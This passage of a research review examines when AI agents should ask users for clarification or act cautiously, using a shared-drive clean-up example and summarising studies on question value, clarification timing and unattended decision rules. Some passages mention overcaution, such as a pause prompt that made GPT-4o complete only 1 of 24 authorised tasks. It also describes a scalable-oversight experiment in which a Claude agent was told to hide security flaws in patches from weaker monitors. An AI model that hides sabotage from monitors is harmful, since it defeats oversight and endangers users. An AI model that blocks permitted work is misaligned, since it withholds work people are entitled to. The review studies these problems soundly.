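| Agent told the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR's prompt included other people's preference profiles as examples. When the prompt also included the person's own profile, REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for Reflection-DPO on people included in its training data. REVOIR led by 13 to 15 percentage points while asking about a fifth as many questions.

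This lead depends on how REVOIR represents its guesses about what the person wants, as well as on its rule for when to ask. Without examples, REVOIR satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, no better than ReAct, when each guess was a complete list of what the person wanted. It reached about 50% when it instead tracked a separate probability for each preference, which made useful questions easier to find.

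More reasoning did not lead to better decisions about when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini on the factual questions at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, the agent asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. They saw similar trends with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, and suggest that the extra reasoning goes into composing a better answer. Stronger models were available by late 2026 and may behave differently.

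When Gemini answered directly with some reasoning, it often listed the answer for every version of the film, and it scored higher than the methods that asked questions. The scoring did not penalise length. Listing every answer can be a good alternative to asking when the user only wants information, but it doesn't work when the agent must choose between actions, such as deleting a file or keeping it.

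REVOIR also looks only one question ahead. Suppose two colleagues each have a 0.6 probability of needing the raw data, independently of each other, and the payoffs are those of θ2 if either needs it and of θ1 if neither does. The agent should keep the data for now. If the first colleague says no, keeping it is still best, because the second may need it. Each question is therefore worth nothing by itself, so an agent that looks one question ahead will ask neither. But together the questions are worth 1.6, because there is a 0.16 probability that neither colleague needs the data and the agent can gain 10 by deleting it.

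REVOIR also doesn't yet mix questions freely with actions. In the breakfast task, it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other methods could ask along the way. So it couldn't put off a question until the answer mattered, as the pie-baking robot could. In both experiments a language model simulated the user, so we don't yet know how well REVOIR works with real people.

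### Which side effects should the agent ask about?

REVOIR needs some estimate of how likely each intent is. A more cautious agent could treat every side effect the user has not approved as forbidden, and ask only about the prohibitions that hinder its task. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) describe a robot that has to switch something off in another room. The shortest route would dirty a carpet. Other routes require opening a door, and some also require moving a box.

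A side effect is worth asking about only if the robot's best plan would cause it under some combination of permissions. To find these side effects, the robot first plans as if everything were allowed and notes what the plan would change. It then forbids those changes in various combinations and plans again, until no new side effects appear. In the example, the robot doesn't need to ask about one box and one door, because no best plan touches them.

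Suppose the robot may interrupt the user only once, to ask about at most k side effects. For each possible set of k, Zhang and colleagues calculate how much better the robot could have done by asking about a different set, under the permissions that make this difference largest. They call this difference the maximum regret, and the robot asks about the set for which it is smallest. This method requires no probabilities. In simulations with ten carpets in random places, it found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in less time. It had the greatest advantage over simpler methods when many carpets mattered and the robot could ask about only a few.

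This approach assumes that the robot already has a safe plan and is looking for a better one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the case where it has none. The goal is to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible on average.

One of their examples also applies to the shared drive. Suppose the agent can free enough space only if it pauses the nightly backup, which the user allows with probability 0.5. It must also either compress some images or move a colleague's folder, each of which the user allows with probability 0.6. Asking about the backup first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a "no" rules out both plans at once. Always asking next about the action the user is most likely to allow, which means starting with the images or the folder, takes 2.24.

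Finding the best order of questions becomes slow when there are many side effects, so Zhang and colleagues developed a shortcut. A safe plan exists once the user has approved at least one item in every *blocking set*, a minimal set of changes that would rule out all plans if the user forbade them all. Here the blocking sets are the backup alone, and the images together with the folder. No safe plan exists once every plan contains a forbidden change. The shortcut is to ask the question expected to make the most progress towards these two conclusions. In simulations with 10 to 14 carpets, it needed nearly as few questions as the best order. Computing the best order took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets.

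Both methods assume that the user always answers correctly and that permission for one change gives no information about whether the user would permit another. The cautious default also leads to questions that have little value. If the agent were 99% sure that the user wanted the old files gone, a perfect answer would be worth only 0.16, but an agent that treats unapproved deletion as forbidden would still have to ask.

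### How often must an agent ask to avoid a catastrophe?

All of these calculations concern a single task. An agent that works for years will meet situations that nobody thought to include in its list of objectives or side effects, and some mistakes will be permanent. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that begins with no knowledge of which actions are dangerous. At each step it can either act or ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent never observes how risky an action was. It has to avoid catastrophe almost as reliably as the mentor over the whole period, while asking for help in a shrinking share of steps.

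In the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking a mentor for help falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of steps grows, even if the mentor never would. The proof relies on many small risks adding up. For example, suppose that situations fall into 10,000 groups, that one of two actions is safe in each group, and that knowing the mentor's choice in one group doesn't help predict it in the others. The wrong action causes a catastrophe with a probability of at most 0.00005, and half that on average. An agent that takes a million steps but asks only 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 groups, and will be wrong in about half of them. Its chance of completing all million steps without a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

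The result is more encouraging if the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. In Plaut and colleagues' algorithm for this case, the agent occasionally asks at random to learn the mentor's rule. It also asks whenever the situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent is considering. The random questions limit how often the agent is wrong, and the others limit how dangerous each error can be. On the shared drive, an agent about to delete a folder would ask first unless the mentor had already deleted a similar one.

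The second safeguard requires *local generalization*, which means that if the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the added risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. Two folders can have similar names, sizes and dates even though only one holds the last copy of a dataset. Plaut and colleagues would reply that a good description of the folders would place them far apart, but the agent still needs some way to detect that difference.

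*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to agents that also have to earn reward. This is impossible without help, because an agent can't tell which of two untried actions leads to permanent success and which to permanent failure. With a mentor, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, even though the agent can never start over and may never see the same situation twice.

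For the safety part of the result, the number of questions grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million steps require about 32,000 questions when n is 1, but more than 500,000 when n is 10. When n is 10, the bound on the agent's shortfall compared with the mentor also falls by only about half over those million steps. So the theorem shows that an agent can eventually become self-sufficient, but for a realistic description of a shared drive it gives little assurance about the first million decisions. The agent also learns to be only about as safe as its mentor.

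### Can training teach a model to ask?

REVOIR does its calculations at run time, while other methods train the model to ask good questions without explicit calculation. STaR-GATE (2024) and CollabLLM (2025) reward a model for the quality of the responses that follow its questions. This approximates the value of information, since a question that doesn't improve the response earns no extra reward. But Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that such methods usually assume a fixed burden on the user, and that in STaR-GATE the conversation ends once the assistant commits to an answer. A model trained that way gets no chance to learn when a correction would burden the user less than a question.

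What a model learns may also not transfer to other tasks. In the breakfast task, STaR-GATE did no better than the same model without training. Reflection-DPO trains a model on questions whose answers would have helped it imitate a teacher that knows the user's preferences. It worked fairly well on the breakfast task, but when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adapted it to the factual questions, it scored 0.45, lower than answering without asking anything. They suspect that the training rewarded questions that made a short reference answer more probable, rather than questions that helped the model write a good answer of its own. They also had few training examples.

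In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) train a separate model, the clarifier, that watches an agent handle customer requests. After each of the agent's tool calls, the clarifier can ask the user a question. Its reward is how much the user's answer increases the log-probability it assigns to the text of the user's true goal, averaged over the words of that text. If it doesn't ask a question, its reward is zero. During training, the simulated user reveals details only in response to specific questions, because otherwise the clarifier could get rewards for asking vague ones.

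They trained a small model on retail requests and tested it on new retail requests and on airline requests, which it had never seen.

| Clarifier | Retail success | Airline success | Clarifier turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Rewarded for questions that a language model rates highly | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Rewarded for the goal's final probability | 15.6% | 10.0% | 2.4 |
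| Rewarded for information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

The fourth version does worse because its reward is also high when the goal was obvious before it asked. The information-gain version asked least and succeeded most often, but its lead over no clarifier was about two tasks in each domain, out of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. Deng and colleagues report that the success rate improved by an average of 3.7% across five agents, with 0.3 extra steps per task.

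Information gain is less likely to reward irrelevant questions here, because the text of the goal mostly describes what the task requires. A question about which experiment mattered most would receive little reward unless the goal mentioned it. But the reward treats every word of the goal as equally important, so a question that recovers a long delivery note can score higher than one that reveals whether to cancel the order. It also includes no penalty for taking up the user's time. Rewarding the clarifier for the agent's eventual success would address the equal weighting, but evaluating a single question would then require running the task to the end.

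## How early must a clarification arrive to be useful?

In the shared drive example, a perfect answer about the raw data is worth 4 before the agent starts and nothing once the data is gone. In a longer task, only some steps depend on the missing fact, so the value of an answer may fall quickly or slowly. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, proposes a model of this decline and reports a large experiment to measure it.

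### The commitment model

Let V(t) be the value of receiving the missing information at time t. The *commitment* C(t) is the fraction of the agent's actions so far that depended on that information. According to the model,

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t)).

The agent cannot take back what it has already done on a wrong guess, so a clarification can only improve the work that remains.

Suppose the agent lists the files on the drive in four actions and then deletes twelve folders one at a time. The listing is the same whether or not the group needs the raw data, so C is still 0 after four actions and the answer is worth at most 4. After four deletions, half of the eight actions have depended on the answer, so C is 0.5 and the answer is worth at most 2. After all twelve deletions, C is 0.75 and the answer is worth at most 1.

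The formula is only a rough guide. If the agent skipped the listing and began by deleting a folder, C would be 1 after a single action, and the formula would put the answer's value at zero with eleven folders still intact. In fact, the answer keeps nearly all its value until the agent reaches the folder that holds the raw data. If deleted folders go to a recycle bin, the agent can also undo the deletions.

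Gulati and colleagues used the model to predict how different kinds of information would lose value with delay, but they did not measure C. The desired output affects almost every later step, so information about it should lose its value early. The location of the data affects fewer steps, and the agent may find it by exploring, so the value of being told where the data is should decline gradually. A rule that arrives late may force the agent to redo work, which could cancel part of the benefit of learning it.

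### How LHAW makes instructions incomplete

To test these predictions, the researchers needed tasks with a known piece of information missing. They took 84 from *LHAW* (Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows), a collection built at the data company Scale AI (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026). LHAW starts with complete instructions from existing benchmarks. A language model then marks the pieces of information in them and sorts these pieces into four types.

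| Type | What the agent lacks | Example for the shared drive |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | Whether to delete the files or archive them |
| Constraint | Rules, limits and exceptions | "Except the raw data" |
| Input | Where to find the data or tools | Which drive to clear |
| Context | Background knowledge | What the group means by an "old" experiment |

"Goal" here is much narrower than the objective θ. It includes details such as a report's file format, but the most important exception on the shared drive would count as a constraint.

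The language model also rates how much harm a wrong guess would do and how easily the agent could guess correctly. It then rewrites the instruction to leave out one or two pieces of information, prioritizing those that are important and hard to guess. For example, an agent can often find the name of an input file by listing a folder, but someone has to tell it what to call the output.

Some omissions do not matter. One rewritten payroll task omits the instruction to calculate each employee's earnings but still requires a spreadsheet with a "Total Earnings" column. Pu and colleagues therefore ran agents on each rewritten task several times and recorded whether they always failed, sometimes succeeded or reliably filled the gap. The researchers discarded rewrites that had become different but complete tasks, as when a request for users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request for all users.

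The released collection has 285 tasks, all made by deleting information. In a trial on office tasks, the agent succeeded on 19.2% of tasks when vague wording replaced the information, compared with 29.6% when the information was deleted. Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague phrase such as "the file" encourages the agent to guess confidently, while missing information may be easier to notice.

### Supplying the missing fact partway through

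Gulati and colleagues first measured how many actions each model needed with the complete instruction. They then gave each model the incomplete version and inserted the missing fact as a user message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number. The message might begin "By the way" and state where the data is. The model could not ask questions, so the experiment measures the effect of timing separately from the model's ability to notice that information is missing. For comparison, each model also attempted the task with the complete instruction, and with the incomplete instruction and no clarification.

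The 84 tasks came from MCP-Atlas (short tasks using software tools), TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated company) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real code). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all of them, while DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only the MCP-Atlas tasks. Each model attempted each of its tasks three times per condition, for a total of 6,048 runs. The table shows how often at least one of the three attempts succeeded. A "pair" is one task attempted by one model.

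| Missing information | Tasks | Pairs | Complete instruction | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Tool use | 18 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Goal | Office work | 65 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Goal | Code repair | 21 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Input | Tool use | 28 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
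| Input | Office work | 50 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Input | Code repair | 24 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through the run was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it at 70% no longer helped. These tasks take 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means after the first or second action. They typically have one correct approach, and an agent that starts with the wrong tools wastes much of its run. In code repair, clarifying the goal at 90% still raised the success rate from 0.46 to 0.71, probably because an agent can rewrite code it has already written.

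Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the benefit of late messages in code repair. Some repairs took only one action with the complete instruction, so all five messages arrived at the same point. A separate message may also be more noticeable than the same words inside a long instruction. That could help explain why repairs succeeded more often when the input arrived at 10% than with the complete instruction, although Gulati and colleagues note that the difference could be due to chance.

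Other coding studies have mixed results on late information. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), agents implemented newly revealed requirements on the first attempt in 77.3% of cases, but they sometimes left earlier requirements unfinished. Scale Labs found that the best models solved about half of its coding tasks from a single complete request, but only a quarter when a user revealed the requirements over several turns.

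### How general are the results?

The abstract of the timing paper makes three general claims, which rest mainly on the tool-use tasks. One is that goal clarification loses nearly all its value after 10% of the task. That is roughly true for tool use, where a quarter of the benefit remains when clarification arrives 30% of the way through, but in code repair about two thirds remains even at 90%.

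The abstract also states that input clarification keeps its value until about halfway. But in the tool-use tasks, supplying the input at 50% raised success only from 0.33 to 0.36, an eighth of the benefit of a complete instruction. Goal clarification at the same point provided a tenth of that benefit, so the two types hardly differ by then. The value of input clarification did decline more gradually in code repair.

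The code-repair results contradict the third claim, that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. All four types of information still helped at 70% and 90%. The claim's best support is the drop from 0.33 to 0.25 when the input arrived 90% of the way through a tool-use task.

Many of these differences involve only a few tasks. The fall from 0.78 to 0.39 is a change from 14 successful pairs to 7, and the pairs are not independent because several models attempted the same tasks. Context had only 5 pairs in tool use and 12 in code repair. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Gulati and colleagues found a significant benefit only for goals and constraints, in tasks where agents always failed without the information, and when the clarification arrived no later than 30% of the way through.

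The office tasks were too hard to show much about timing. Even with complete instructions, agents succeeded on only 20% to 29% of the goal and input tasks and none of the constraint tasks. Gulati and colleagues report that the models closely matched in which office tasks they completed at each clarification time, and conclude that timing effects depend mostly on the task. But timing made little difference in these tasks, so the similarity may only show that the models could complete the same tasks.

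Success rates also don't measure the extra work an agent can do before a late clarification, even if it then succeeds. In code repair, agents that received the clarification at 10% had already taken an average of 0.7 actions that were absent from the runs with complete instructions. When it arrived at 90%, the average was 10.4. Some of those actions may have been useful exploration, so these figures are upper limits on wasted work.

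### When do models ask on their own?

In a second study, Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions during office tasks with missing information, running 100 sessions per model. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude 50%. The paper calls these sessions unscripted, but the prompt included a warning that critical information might be missing and an instruction to ask for it.

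Gulati and colleagues conclude that the models ask about goals too late. But the evidence that goals must be clarified early comes mostly from the tool-use tasks. In the office tasks, where they recorded the models' questions, supplying the goal did not measurably help at any point. GPT-5.2 also asked earlier and more often than Claude but succeeded in only 3% of sessions, compared with Claude's 11%. The models differ in other ways too, so this doesn't show that asking less is better.

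The rates also depend heavily on the setup. In Pu and colleagues' own tests on incomplete office tasks, the same three models asked in 87%, 79% and 32% of runs. In their tool-use tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs when the prompt described a user waiting to answer, and 124 when it described a busy executive. Some newer models also seldom ask. On the information tasks in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model exceeded 5%.

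Bad timing may also be a smaller problem than bad questions. Pu and colleagues used a language model to look for faults in runs where the agent asked a question. It found timing or strategy problems in at most 4% of these runs for each agent model tested, but poor question quality in 45% to 97%, often because the agent had combined several questions into one.

### Looking around before asking

An agent that asks questions before it investigates may not know which ones matter. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks with several hidden gaps. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but 11% when it had only the written request. The researchers designed the gaps to emerge during the work, so the difference may be smaller on other tasks. The difference was smallest for contradictory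 information, which an agent can often spot in the request itself.

Exploration can also make a question unnecessary. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,022 steps from simulated customer-service tasks and found that 89.1% of the missing information concerned the outside world, such as a booking record or an airline's rules, while the other 10.9% had to come from the user. The planning instructions for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, preserved in *plan prompt (#9975)*, likewise tell the agent to "explore first, ask second".

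But sometimes the agent can't tell what to look up until it understands the goal. If a customer wants a "later" flight, the agent should ask what "later" means before it searches, though it shouldn't ask for a ticket number that is already in the booking system. In Li and colleagues' method, a language model proposes several interpretations of the request and predicts the next action under each. If the interpretations lead to different actions, the agent asks the user. If the goal is clear enough but the next action is still uncertain, it looks for facts. On retail and airline tasks, the method averaged a 28.17% success rate, 4.57 percentage points higher than the best earlier method they tested.

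Some questions arise only after the work has begun, so an agent that asks all its questions at the start will miss them. *RepoMAS* (2026) studies "progressively specified tasks", in which some requirements become clear only through tool use or test results. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* likewise warns users that unknowns can appear deep in implementation, even after planning.

In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), one agent watched for missing information while another edited the code. The pair completed 69.4% of underspecified tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. According to the article *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), the pair asked 41.8% of its questions early and 43.4% in the middle, while the single agent asked 43.9% of its questions late. The pair may also have done better because it had a separate agent to detect gaps, so the result doesn't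 show that timing made the difference.

The commitment model helps reconcile early and late asking, because exploration that would be the same under every answer does not commit the agent further. The answer must arrive before the first action that depends on it and is hard to undo, however much of the task is done. On the shared drive, the agent could spend half its steps listing files and reading the manuscript draft, and an answer about the raw data would still be in time if it came before the first deletion. If the user usually takes an hour to reply, the agent should send the question as soon as it knows what to ask and keep listing files while it waits.

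## How should the agent act when nobody can answer?

An agent that works overnight, or for a user who has gone on holiday, may have to act only on the beliefs it already has. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes two extreme ways to act on uncertain predictions. One is to avoid all action, which is safe but useless. The other is to maximise expected payoff and accept a significant chance of a bad outcome. Decision theorists and AI researchers have proposed several rules between these extremes.

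### Three rules for the shared drive

The *regret* of an action is how much less it yields than the best action for the same objective. In the original table for the shared drive, the best payoff is 10 under θ1 (free up space) and 6 under θ2 (the group needs the raw data). Archiving yields 2 either way, so its regret is 10 − 2 = 8 under θ1 and 6 − 2 = 4 under θ2.

| Action | Payoffs (θ1, θ2) | Expected payoff | Worst payoff | Regrets (θ1, θ2) | Largest regret |
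|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all the old files | 10, −10 | **5** | −10 | 0, 16 | 16 |
| Archive them | 2, 2 | 2 | **2** | 8, 4 | 8 |
| Keep them | 0, 6 | 1.5 | 0 | 10, 0 | 10 |
| Delete only the temporary files | 5, 1 | 4 | 1 | 5, 5 | **5** |

An agent that maximises expected payoff deletes everything. One that follows *maximin* chooses the action whose worst payoff is highest, so it archives the files. One that follows *minimax regret* chooses the action whose largest possible regret is smallest, so it deletes only the temporary files.

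All three rules require payoffs for each possible objective, but only expected payoff requires probabilities. Maximin also depends on the zero point of each objective's payoff scale. If we add 10 to every payoff under θ2, maximin now favours deleting only the temporary files, while the other two rules give the same answers. Under minimax regret, the choice can depend on an option the agent doesn't choose. If the agent has no permission to delete everything, the best payoff under θ1 falls to 5. Archiving then has a largest regret of 4, compared with 5 for deleting the temporary files, so the agent archives instead.

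Whether the agent should use the probabilities depends on how reliable they are. If three in four users who send this request want everything gone, deleting everything on 100 such drives yields an average total of 500, compared with 400 for deleting only the temporary files. If the true share is one in two, the totals fall to 0 and 300.

The agent can also express its doubt as a range. Suppose it is confident only that the probability of θ1 is between 0.6 and 0.9. The lowest expected payoff in that range is 2 for deleting everything and 3.4 for deleting only the temporary files, so a cautious agent would delete only the temporary files. For any range that includes 0.75, a cautious agent would delete everything only if the lower end is above 0.6875, and would archive only if the lower end is below 0.25.

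### Minimax regret over a whole task

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply minimax regret to tasks with many steps. The agent knows how its actions change the world, but knows only a set ℛ of reward functions that might be the true one. For example, it may have an upper and a lower bound for each reward. A policy is described by a list f, which gives the total discounted probability of being in each state and taking each action there. The policy's value under a reward function r is r·f, the sum of each reward times its entry in f. The agent then looks for the f that achieves

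min over f of max over r in ℛ of max over g of (r·g − r·f),

where g is the policy that would have been best under r. If this minimum is δ, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ in expected value, whichever reward function in ℛ is the true one.

This approach takes a lot of computation. Planners usually work backwards one step at a time, but here that would allow the worst-case reward function to change at every step, even though the user has only one. Regan and Boutilier instead find the best policy against a short list of reward functions, search ℛ for the function under which that policy has the most regret, add it to the list, and repeat until the search finds nothing worse. The search needs a yes-or-no variable for every combination of state and action, so exact solutions are feasible only for small problems. A faster approximation had an average error well under 10%.

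Their experiments also suggest that an agent could work unattended with most of the uncertainty about its rewards unresolved, if the user first resolves the small part that affects its choices. In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, a program asked yes-or-no questions about the size of particular rewards, using the minimax-regret solution to decide which ones mattered. It needed fewer than 100 questions on average to find a provably optimal policy, yet 67.8% of the initial uncertainty about the rewards remained.

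### Quantilisation

Minimax regret does not protect against a harm that every reward function in ℛ leaves out. Jessica Taylor designed *quantilisation* for payoffs that omit something people care about. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

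A quantiliser needs a *base distribution*, such as the actions people usually take in the same situation. *when to use quantilization* defines the rule: the agent ranks the actions by expected payoff and picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) expresses this with a threshold, the lowest payoff that a random draw from the base distribution exceeds with probability at most q. Actions above the threshold become 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution, and actions exactly at the threshold share the remaining probability.

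Suppose 4% of the group's members would respond to the clean-up request by deleting everything, 46% by deleting only the temporary files, 30% by archiving and 20% by keeping everything. With q at 0.2, the agent deletes everything with probability 0.04/0.2 = 0.2 and otherwise deletes only the temporary files, for an expected payoff of 4.2. Raising q to 0.5 cuts the probability of deleting everything by more than half, to 0.08, and lowers the expected payoff by 0.12, to 4.08. But if q is 0.04 or less, the agent always deletes everything, like an agent that maximises expected payoff.

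Quantilisation never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution. For any kind of harm, including one nobody has thought of, the expected amount is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be if the agent imitated people. Among all rules that guarantee this for every possible kind of harm, quantilisation has the highest expected utility.

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. *when to use quantilization* assumes that people who state a reward may forget to mention some failures, but will mention the mistakes they often make themselves. If the group's members often delete one another's data without noticing, the agent may do so up to 1/q times as often. The bound also weakens when harm requires several decisions. Suppose losing the data requires deleting both the original and the backup, and people independently delete each 4% of the time.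 They would delete both 0.16% of the time, but an agent that quantilises each decision separately with q at 0.2 could delete both 4% of the time, or 25 times as often.

### Pessimism about plausible worlds

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) restrict worst-case reasoning to possibilities the agent finds plausible. Their agent has many *world-models* that predict its observations and rewards, and it assigns each model a probability. It selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the selected models.

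If θ1 and θ2 are the only two models, an agent with β at 0.8 has to consider both, so it archives the files. With β at 0.7, θ1 is enough by itself, so the agent ignores θ2 and deletes everything. A low β can therefore make an agent less cautious than one that maximises expected payoff.

A pessimistic agent avoids trying new things, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. For an agent working on the shared drive at night, the mentor could be the group's standard archiving script. To decide whether to defer, the agent draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It defers if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

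In the long run, the agent earns at least as much as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove a safety guarantee for events that have never happened before. For any such event E in a broad class, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the initial probability of a particular world-model. This model matches the real world until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Nothing the agent sees before E can count against it relative to the true model, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps considering it. In that model causing E is worth nothing, so the agent either does something else or defers. The designers never have to describe E.

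But β may have to be extremely close to 1. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.99999999. Letting the mentor act alone for a long time first can raise w. The method is also computationally intractable except with very simple world-models, and the results about reward and deferral hold only in the long run. The agent must also see its reward after every step, and the agent at the shared drive doesn't. The guarantee stops applying to an event once it has happened, so if the mentor has ever deleted somebody's only copy of a dataset, the agent may do the same.

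### Caution calibrated to a target

Someone has to choose q or β in advance. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe an agent that adjusts its caution as it works. Several overseers, which can be smaller AI models, score each action the agent is considering. The penalty Δ is the total difference between these scores and the scores of a harmless baseline action, an idea adapted from attainable utility preservation. The agent chooses the action with the highest U − λΔ, where U is its own estimate of the action's value. It then observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates λ:

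new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α).

Here α is the target rate of violations and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α at 0.05, one full violation raises λ as much as 19 harmless steps lower it.

Let λ̄ be a level of caution at which the agent always chooses the baseline. The baseline causes no loss, so λ can never rise much above λ̄, and violations cannot exceed the target for long without pushing λ up to that level. If λ starts at λ₀, the average loss over T steps is at most

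α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T.

This holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. If λ̄ = 1, λ₀ = 0, η = 0.1 and the target is 5%, the guaranteed upper bound is 16% after 100 steps and 5.11% after 10,000.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues. For each issue, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. Half the time, the researchers told the agent to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten overseers running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch after seeing only four random files from the project. The patch written with the least effort was the baseline.

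| Setting | Flawed patches chosen | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method met its targets, but the overseers contributed little. Choosing randomly between the first and last rows, with suitable weights, would have solved 13.5%, 15.0% and 18.5% of issues at the same three rates of flawed patches. The guarantee holds even with poor overseers, because an agent whose overseers miss the flaws chooses the baseline more often.

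The overseers appear to have been more useful in a text adventure with ethical choices. With a target of 10%, avoidable violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9% of steps, while the average reward fell only from 54.0 to 49.0. Always choosing the least harmful action earned 35.0.

The main difficulty for an unattended agent is that someone has to report the losses. If reports arrive at most D steps late, the bound rises by only D/T, so the method could suit an agent whose user reviews its work every morning. The method can't help if nobody ever checks. Overman and Bayati also warn that it is not well suited to very rare catastrophes. A 5% target allows one violation in twenty steps, and a single violation could destroy the only copy of the raw data.

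### Informed abstention

An agent can also hold back one action without abandoning the task, which *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls *informed abstention*. The agent pauses before its next tool call, names the condition that isn't met and takes a specific step to resolve it. If an input is missing, such as which of two employees should get a bonus, it asks. If it can't confirm a fact, it makes one limited check. If it lacks approval for an important change, it states exactly what it intends to do and waits. If none of this works, it hands the decision to a person, with a record of what it tried and what remains to be decided.

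The agent working on the shared drive at night can check for a backup but cannot get approval, so it would leave the raw data alone, write the user a note and continue with the rest of the work.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that current benchmarks discourage agents from pausing because they score only completed tasks, so an agent gets credit for a lucky guess but not for a justified pause. They cite Kapoor and colleagues, who observed that graders for web agents give the same score, zero, for abstaining and for leaking the user's credit card details. But they also call an agent that refuses everything "broken", so they propose measuring both how often an agent stops when it should and how often it proceeds when it should.

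They also argue that instructions in the prompt aren't enough. In simulated personnel and server-management tasks, a prompt that told GPT-4o to pause when necessary reduced the number of authorised tasks it completed from 19 of 24 to 1. A separate program that checked each tool call before it ran raised this to 22 and blocked 90% of the hazardous actions. However, GPT-5.4-mini and two Gemini models completed more authorised tasks with the prompt than without it. The separate program works only if someone specifies in advance what each tool requires, which is hard for an agent with hundreds of tools.

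### When the principal cannot compare the outcomes

So far, each objective has ranked every outcome. But suppose the user cares about both free space and reproducible results, and has no fixed rate for trading one against the other. Deleting everything scores 10 for space and 0 for reproducibility, while a partial clean-up scores 5 for each. Averaging the scores with equal weights gives both options 5 and treats them as interchangeable, even though deleting everything gives up reproducibility altogether. The user's preferences are *incomplete*, meaning that neither option is better but they aren't equally good either, and learning more about the files wouldn't settle the choice.

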